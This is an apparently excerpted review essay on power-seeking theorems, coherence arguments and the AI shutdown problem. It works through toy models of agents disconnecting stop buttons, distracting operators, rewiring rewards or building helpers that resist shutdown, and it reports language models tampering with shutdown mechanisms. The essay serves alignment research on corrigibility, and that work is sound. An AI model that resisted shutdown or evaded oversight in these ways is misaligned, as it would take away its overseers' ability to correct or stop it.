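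A larger difficulty is that many positions can't be ranked. Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent with the power to veto rules out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely. An agent with the power to promote raises one outcome's probability to 3/12, and the others have a probability of 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to promote it, which gives 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which power is more attractive depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the random agent's choices in the required way.

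He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little in a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An expected-utility maximiser can do no better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. This is his strongest reply to the difficulty with vetoes and promotions, since someone with absolute power can both veto and promote.

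The reply depends on whether outcomes are final states of the world or whole histories. Once an agent has seized power, it can no longer bring about a history in which it never did. This doesn't matter if outcomes are final states and no trace of the seizure remains. But if outcomes are whole histories, an agent that objects to seizing power can't gain absolute power that way, because seizing power rules out the history it likes best.

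Tarsney considers agents that object to certain actions, and answers that someone who knows nothing about an agent should think it no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. The two possibilities would then balance, leaving a tendency towards power. This answer works if the aversion or attraction is a separate amount added to the value of the outcome, but fails if the agent may value every combination of actions and observations independently, as it does when the lamp agent has eight histories on each side.

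### From useful power to catastrophe

Even a convincing theorem about what most goals favour would fall far short of establishing that AI systems will cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that these agents would pursue those means so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

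Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI agents would care too little about such things for those values to restrain them.

The usual informal argument for that conclusion is that developers will deploy misaligned agents. Rewards can fail to capture what people want, goals that worked in training can lead to strange behaviour elsewhere, and bad goals are hard to detect. Thorstad accepts all this, but points out that an agent which values green tea slightly too much is also misaligned. A catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that has some other goal strong enough to outweigh it. His examples of known failures come mostly from simple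 systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He expects broadly trained systems to make fewer such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

That refusal is weak evidence that the moral objection would guide the model's conduct over a long task. It does show that the model understands the objection, and Thorstad is right that older thought experiments about literal-minded machines often assumed it wouldn't. But in Zhou and Ackerman's writing tests, for example, the outcomes models chose when asked had no visible effect on how hard they worked. The best reply to Thorstad here is that developers would need to be confident before deployment that a model will act on the objection, and its understanding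 alone doesn't give them that confidence.

Thorstad challenged the formal results in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In the 2026 paper he concentrates on Turner and colleagues, and his first objection is that their theorems support the wrong step in the argument. If most goals favour avoiding shutdown, then an agent already bent on disempowering humanity would probably resist being switched off, but it doesn't follow that agents would want to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but power in their sense is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could use it to save whales, for example.

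Someone could reply that when agents want different things, one agent's power to get its way is often another's inability to prevent it. Tarsney finds this plausible but leaves the question of when it holds to future work. In his own contrasting example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so in his sense they all have absolute power over the order at once.

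Thorstad next objects with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else, and the theorems imply that most rearrangements favour entering it. With 100 dream states and two lamp states, about 98% do. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Defenders could instead say that any sensible agent would regard the dream states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

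The best answer to the dilemma uses Turner's point about features. If the agent's goals don't distinguish between numbers of sheep, all of Dreamland counts as one option, and the share that favours staying out is back to 2/3. But then counting options works only if we already know which differences the agent cares about. The same issue arises in the lamp example, where eight ways of pressing dead buttons cancel the case for staying on only if the agent cares which buttons it pressed.

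Thorstad's last objection is his most important. An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them, which matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a utility function that favours robbery. Adding blackmail and murder as options gives many more versions that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal. His upbringing made some of these versions much more likely than others, and training might do the same for an AI system.

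The objection succeeds against anyone who reads 8/9 or 2/3 as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. Defenders can still use the count as a starting point for someone who knows little about how training shapes goals. Tarsney adds that precise numbers may not matter much, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that the goals of actual systems are close to random. Showing that would require evidence about training, and he and Thorstad leave this question the most open.

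*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the question of which goals are likely. It treats human override as a loss to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence, without using a distribution over goals. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. An argument of this kind also needs a premise that excludes some goals, because a lamp agent that likes the blank screen best loses nothing when somebody switches it off.

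## Rechecking arguments about coherence and shutdown

The theorems about power-seeking start from a set of possible goals and show what behaviour would serve most of them, whereas the coherence argument starts from rationality. According to this argument, if an agent's choices don't fit together, somebody can offer it a series of trades that it will accept one by one and that end in a sure loss. A capable AI system would not go on accepting such losses, so it will act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, and will therefore pursue goals in the world.

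Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the step from avoiding losses to having a utility function in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The last step concerns consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, which Grace calls goal-directedness in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021).

### Paying to go round in a circle

Yudkowsky imagines a restaurant customer who pays a cent to exchange one pizza for another, then pays again to exchange that one, and so on in a circle. In an abstract version, an agent with 100 cents pays one cent to move from state A to state B, another to move from B to C, and a third to move from C back to A. This leaves it in A with 97 cents.

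If the agent cares only about where it ends up and how much money it has left, it has made a mistake by its own standards, because it could have stayed in A and kept the 3 cents. No utility function on the three states explains its trades, because B would need a higher utility than A, C a higher one than B, and A a higher one than C.

Now suppose the agent cares *when* it is in each state. It values being in B at step 1, C at step 2 and A at step 3 at 3 cents each, and the pattern repeats every three steps. One trip round is worth 9 cents and costs 3, for a gain of 6. Staying in A costs nothing but is worth only 3. The agent makes the same trades as before, and they are now the best it can do.

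Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point about the pizzas in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. A customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen is buying cheap entertainment. Whether the trades are a mistake depends on what the agent values:

| What has value | Is going round in a circle a mistake? |
|---|---|
| The final state and the money left | Yes. The agent is back in A with 3 cents less |
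| Each state, with rewards added up | Yes. Once in the best of the three states, the agent could stay there for free and earn at least as much at every step |
| Each move, with rewards added up | Not if every move is worth more than a cent |
| Each state at each time, with rewards added up | Not with the values above |

The last two rows are sums of Markov rewards, although the last needs a state that includes a clock. Requiring additive rewards is therefore not enough to make circling a mistake, because the rewards must also depend only on the original states.

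### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the general objection in 2018. For any deterministic policy, we can assign a value of 1 to the action it chooses after each history and 0 to every other action. An agent following that policy earns 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. (If some actions end the interaction early, the values have to stay at 0 after the first deviation. Otherwise the agent could gain by deviating once and continuing for longer.) Every deterministic policy therefore maximises some utility function over histories, even the policy of a robot that only twitches. So we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility in this sense.

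Shah's values also form an additive reward. If the agent's action depends only on the current state, this reward is Markov, and it is the same one that can make any chosen deterministic policy optimal in a known environment. So the objection applies to reward functions as well as utility functions, unless something limits what the rewards may depend on.

One reply is that the coherence argument was meant for states of the world. Byrnes reads the pizza example this way, because it assumes that the customer cares which pizza they end up eating. Under that assumption, the customer loses money and gets nothing in return. But the states have to be coarse, because a complete description of the world after the third trade includes traces of the trades, such as the customer's bank statement and the waiter's fatigue. A utility function on complete states could therefore still assign value to making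 the trades.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but responds with an appeal to simplicity. A mechanical description of the twitching robot is shorter than a description of it as maximising some utility function. For a strong chess program, the description in terms of goals is shorter, and "it tries to win" predicts more than pages about its circuits. If simple utility functions are more likely than arbitrary ones, most of Shah's constructions hardly matter in practice. This is a sensible way to tell goal-directed systems from others, but an agent can avoid every sure loss and still, like the robot, not count as goal-directed.

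The strongest reply is that people want useful AI systems, ones that finish programs and run successful experiments, so they train them on results. Such training will tend to remove a habit of spending resources only to end up back at the start, even though some utility function would justify the habit. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to act on preferences about the distant future. Grace defends a weaker claim than the original argument, that coherence is a *force* towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that already cares somewhat about outcomes, and notices that it keeps spending resources to return to A, has a reason to change.

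This reply succeeds, but it replaces the argument's starting point. The claim that AI systems will care about outcomes now depends on what developers want and how they train the systems, and evidence about training could overturn it. The argument uses the coherence theorems only after that, to describe how an agent that cares about outcomes should weigh them.

### Avoiding losses with a rule about the past

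Even an agent that cares about outcomes can avoid sure losses without having a single utility function. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) gives an example of incomplete preferences about ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Utilities can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as two flavours whose utilities differ.

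The standard argument against incomplete preferences uses a short series of trades. Suppose you prefer mint with chips to plain mint, but have no preference between either of them and pistachio. You hold mint with chips and someone offers you pistachio for it, so you may accept. If they then offer plain mint for the pistachio, you may accept again, and you end up with something worse than what you started with.

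You can prevent this by following the rule of never accepting an option that is worse than one you have already given up. After giving up mint with chips, you refuse plain mint. The rule also stops the circling agent. It pays a cent to move from A to B, which it prefers, but then refuses to pay again to move to C, because it prefers A, which it gave up, to C. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves theorems of this kind in response to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences end up following dominated strategies, which are worse by the agent's own standards than another available strategy.

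An agent that follows the rule needs a memory, because its choice between pistachio and plain mint depends on what it gave up earlier. Thornley notes that some philosophers call this irrational because they think a preference between two options shouldn't depend on the past. Their premise is close to the memorylessness condition, and version B of the promise example is a reason to doubt that rationality requires it. Thornley's own, more practical answer is that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which is all its builder needs to know.

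### A stop button

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the shutdown problem, where the choice of representation has practical consequences. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip per step for ten steps, and an operator intends to press a stop button after the fourth. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each clip, it will ignore the button, because it gets a total of 10 that way and only 4 if it complies.

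A utility function over histories can change this by subtracting 100 from the utility of every history in which the agent keeps working after the operator presses the button. Ignoring the button then has utility $10 - 100 = -90$, so the agent complies. If the state records whether the operator has pressed the button, a Markov reward of −100 for the first clip after a press has the same effect, so obedience is easy to express in either form.

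But the agent can disconnect the button during the first four steps. Then the operator's press never registers, the penalty never applies, and the agent makes all ten clips. Blocking the press is worth 10 and complying is worth 4, as before. The designer can add a penalty for disconnecting the button, but the agent might instead distract the operator or hide whatever would have worried them. Each penalty removes one method, but the agent still has a reason to look for another, because blocking the press yields 6 extra clips.

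Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists the conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set for such an agent in 2015. It should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, make sure that any agents it builds are also corrigible, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. The penalty of 100 secures only the first and last conditions.

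It secures the first only while the stakes are small. If the agent could work for 200 steps, ignoring the button would be worth $200 - 100 = 100$, and complying would still be worth 4. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Benavoli and colleagues proved that no ordinary utility scale can make disobedience impermissible in every case, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer would have to give the stop command strict priority over everything else, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

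A bonus for complying causes a different problem. With a bonus of 5, complying is worth 9 and the agent still blocks the button. With a bonus of 7, complying is worth 11, so the agent has a reason to provoke a press. Only a bonus of exactly 6 leaves it indifferent, and only if the press comes after the fourth clip. Thornley cites two theorems, one from Soares and colleagues, showing that under conditions that seem innocuous, an agent with complete preferences will rarely be indifferent about when somebody shuts it down.

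*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more broadly that no single reward function whose discounted sum the agent maximises can meet all of Soares's conditions across all environments in which the agent can switch itself off or rewire its reward. In these environments, switching off yields 0 forever, while rewiring makes every later step yield more than twice the highest ordinary reward. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no ordinary policy is worth more than 10, whereas rewiring is worth more than 20. Judging the future by the present reward function, the remedy in the system administrator example, removes the incentive to rewire but may leave the agent a reason to keep its operator away from the button.

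Some deployed systems already act like the agent in the example. In 2026 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported that some leading language models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites their work, describes a way to turn any record of an agent's run into a test of how the agent responds to shutdown. Such tests show how a model behaves but not whether anything like a sum of rewards produces that behaviour. Even so, the unfinished task plays the same role in them as the six missing clips do in the example.

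Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive itself. Three of them differ in what the agent's preferences are about:

| Proposal | What guides the agent | Why blocking the button gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference (Armstrong) | One sum of rewards before a press, another after it, and a correction | The correction makes up for whatever the agent loses by a press |
| Preferences about the course of events (Byrnes) | The final result, together with whether people stay in control throughout | Blocking the button takes control away from people |
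| No preference between lengths (Thornley) | A separate utility function for each length of history | The agent doesn't care how long it runs |

### Indifference to the press

Stuart Armstrong, who also proposed the conversion from utilities to rewards, has worked on indifference methods since 2010. The agent follows one reward function $u$ until a press at step $t$ and another, $v$, afterwards. A correction at the moment of the press makes up the difference in what it can expect:

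$$\sum_{k\le t}u_k\;+\;\big(V_u-V_v\big)\;+\;\sum_{k>t}v_k$$

Here $V_u$ is the total reward the agent would have expected from then on without a press, and $V_v$ is the total it expects under the new rewards. Suppose $v$ gives a reward of 2 for stopping at once and nothing for clips. When the press comes after four clips, $V_u = 6$ and $V_v = 2$, so the correction is 4. An agent that complies gets $4 + 4 + 2 = 10$. If it ignores the press, it gets 8, because it misses the 2 for stopping. If it blocks the button, it gets 10, or 9 if blocking takes up a step. Unlike a fixed bonus, the correction adjusts to the time of the press. If the press came after seven clips, the correction would be $3 - 2 = 1$, and an agent that complied would again get 10.

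This reward is still additive, but it depends on the history. The agent has to remember whether the operator has pressed the button, and it needs the values of two different futures to calculate the correction, much as in Armstrong's other construction. A comment on Byrnes's essay points out that the original work on indifference does define its rewards on histories.

The main objection is that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. Thornley says it behaves as if it were certain that nobody will ever shut it down. If the cable to the button contains enough wire for one more paperclip, the agent should use it, since that brings the total to 11. The agent also plans for steps that come after its shutdown. Suppose it could spend the first four steps building a machine that would make three clips in each of the remaining six. Even if the operator is certain to press the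 button after step four, the correction credits the agent with the 18 clips it would have made, so it builds the machine and makes no clips.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong applied the idea to learning in 2016. An agent that people interrupt repeatedly may learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them, and Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can be made to do neither. *The Veto Variable* points out that this guarantee holds only for particular algorithms and only as learning approaches its limit, so it doesn't cover an agent still in training.

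*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a method that can start from any goal. The method keeps that goal while meeting the conditions that the agent obey the button and neither prevent nor cause a press. An extension covers any other agents that the agent builds. According to the paper, the method works even for an agent that is aware of its own existence, so it can also be used with learning methods that have no explicit model of the world.

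### Caring about the course of events

Byrnes suspects that no preference purely about future states can make an agent corrigible, because being able to switch an AI off whenever we want isn't a fact about how things end up. An agent that wanted people to be in control *eventually* could satisfy that preference by taking power now and handing it back much later.

Byrnes therefore sketches a paperclip maker that gives each plan one score for how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and another for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The agent combines them, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. In the stop-button example, suppose the second score adds 10 if people stay in control throughout and 0 otherwise. Complying is then worth $4 + 10 = 14$, while ignoring the button and disconnecting it are each worth 10,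 so the agent complies. It would also lose the 10 points if it planned to rewrite itself without the second score or to build a helper that lacks it.

People remain in control only if they *could* stop the agent, even when they don't want to. This makes the second score a modal task, like being able to return through the storeroom door, so it needs a utility function over possible worlds, not just over the agent's own history.

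One commenter objected that Byrnes's proposal was far too abstract, and that anyone who thinks it works should be able to define "the humans remain in control" mathematically in a toy environment. Byrnes concedes that the agent would have to learn this concept, that the concept might break down in unfamiliar situations, and that whether this can be prevented is a hard and open question. A weighted average also has the same problem as a finite penalty. If the agent could work for 100 steps, blocking the button would be worth 100 and complying still 14, so the weight on control has to grow with what the agent could gain by blocking the button.

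Another worry is that such an agent would lose out to one that cares only about results. Byrnes accepts that an agent that cares only about paperclips will make more of them, but doesn't regard this as a flaw in the design. People care about how outcomes come about as well as the outcomes themselves, and they still invented rocket engines. However, the proposal is still a sketch and lacks the equations or experiments needed to check it.

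### No preference between lengths

Thornley drops the assumption of complete preferences, on which the negative theorems depend. The proposed agent has preferences between histories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between histories of different lengths. For example, it prefers ten clips to nine if both histories last ten steps. It has no preference between four clips in four steps and ten clips in ten steps, even if a thousand clips are added to either option. Here, "no preference" means that the agent chooses at random when offered the two.

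It might seem that such an agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. But outside the laboratory an action almost never settles how long an agent will run. Suppose interfering with the button costs a step's work and makes a successful press much less likely:

| | Leaves the button alone | Interferes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down after 4 steps | 4 clips (probability 90%) | 3 clips (probability 10%) |
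| Shut down after 10 steps | 10 clips (probability 10%) | 9 clips (probability 90%) |
| Expected number of clips | 4.6 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximises expected clips interferes with the button, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because it compares the options one run length at a time. Whether it runs for four steps or ten, it does better if it has left the button alone. Interfering only changes the odds between lengths, and the agent has no preference between those. Thornley compares it to a customer at an ice cream shop that chooses flavours by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

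To make the agent useful, Thornley adds further conditions, from which it follows that the agent ranks options by

$$\sum_{l} u_l(X_l) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sum_{l} p(l\mid X)\,u_l(X_l)$$

where $X_l$ is what option $X$ leads to if the history has length $l$, and $u_l$ is the utility function for that length. In the table, leaving the button alone scores $4 + 10 = 14$ and interfering scores $3 + 9 = 12$. The agent can know perfectly well that interfering would change the probabilities. It acts as if it couldn't change them, and can still invest in the future when a long run is likely, because the designer can give some lengths more weight than others.

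No utility function over histories has expected values that reproduce these choices, because they violate independence. In a version of Thornley's proof, an agent is about to make its first clip, and there are two ways to proceed:

- It leaves the button alone. There is an 80% chance that it stops after one step with 1 clip, and a 20% chance that it runs for two steps and makes 6.
- It resists. The chances are 20% for one step with 1 clip and 80% for two steps with 5.

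The agent leaves the button alone, since 6 is more than 5 and the one-step histories are equally good. Suppose a coin toss comes first, and tails leads to a two-step history with only 1 clip. The average number of clips among the two-step histories is then $(0.1 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 1)/0.6 \approx 1.8$ if the agent will leave the button alone after heads, and $(0.4 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 1)/0.9 \approx 2.8$ if it will resist. So before the toss, the agent prefers to commit to resisting after heads, but once it has seen heads, it prefers not to resist.

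Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". An agent might build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown on its behalf whenever things are going well. Thornley answers that binding itself in this way takes resources, and that without a binding commitment the agent won't resist shutdown, whether the news is good or bad. How reassuring this is depends on how many resources the agent needs to set up such a robot, and a software agent that can start other programs may need few.

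Recklessness is a more serious drawback. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can work honestly for \$1 or steal \$2. If it works, it will almost certainly still be running at the next step, when it would earn another \$100. If it steals, there is a 99% chance that someone shuts it down first. The expected totals are \$100 for working and \$3 for stealing, but the agent steals, because stealing leaves it with \$1 more for any given length of run. Thornley replies that the operator can shut the agent down and retrain it to object to theft. That works only for mistakes people notice and can undo, so it doesn't protect against a first mistake that goes unnoticed or is irreversible.

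Thornley also allows that an agent can sometimes do better by resisting shutdown, even at a fixed length. An agent that is still running after it resisted might take this as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make many more clips. Neither option is then better at every length, so the argument doesn't settle which the agent will choose. The agent might also build its factory on top of the only stop button because the site is convenient, though several separate buttons would deal with that case.

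Of the three proposals, this one comes with a training method. Maximising an ordinary Markov reward gives an agent no reason to choose at random, since some deterministic policy is always optimal. Thornley and colleagues therefore lower the reward each time an agent picks a length it has picked before, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier picks. The agent can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so its best policy is to randomise. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, presented at a conference in 2025, reported that the method worked for simple agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a follow-up by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained neural networks in small grid worlds. Their agents came close to the maximum scores both for choosing each length equally often and for achieving as much as possible within whichever length they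 chose.

These measures test the first step in Thornley's argument, that training can produce agents without a preference between lengths. The case for safety also requires a later step, that agents which choose lengths at random will refuse to give up something they want for better odds of a long run. Thornley expects competent agents to learn this on their own, because training punishes them for spending a user's money to shift the odds between outcomes the user has no preference between. Researchers could test this directly by offering an agent the choice in the table, with the clips replaced by whatever it has learned to want.
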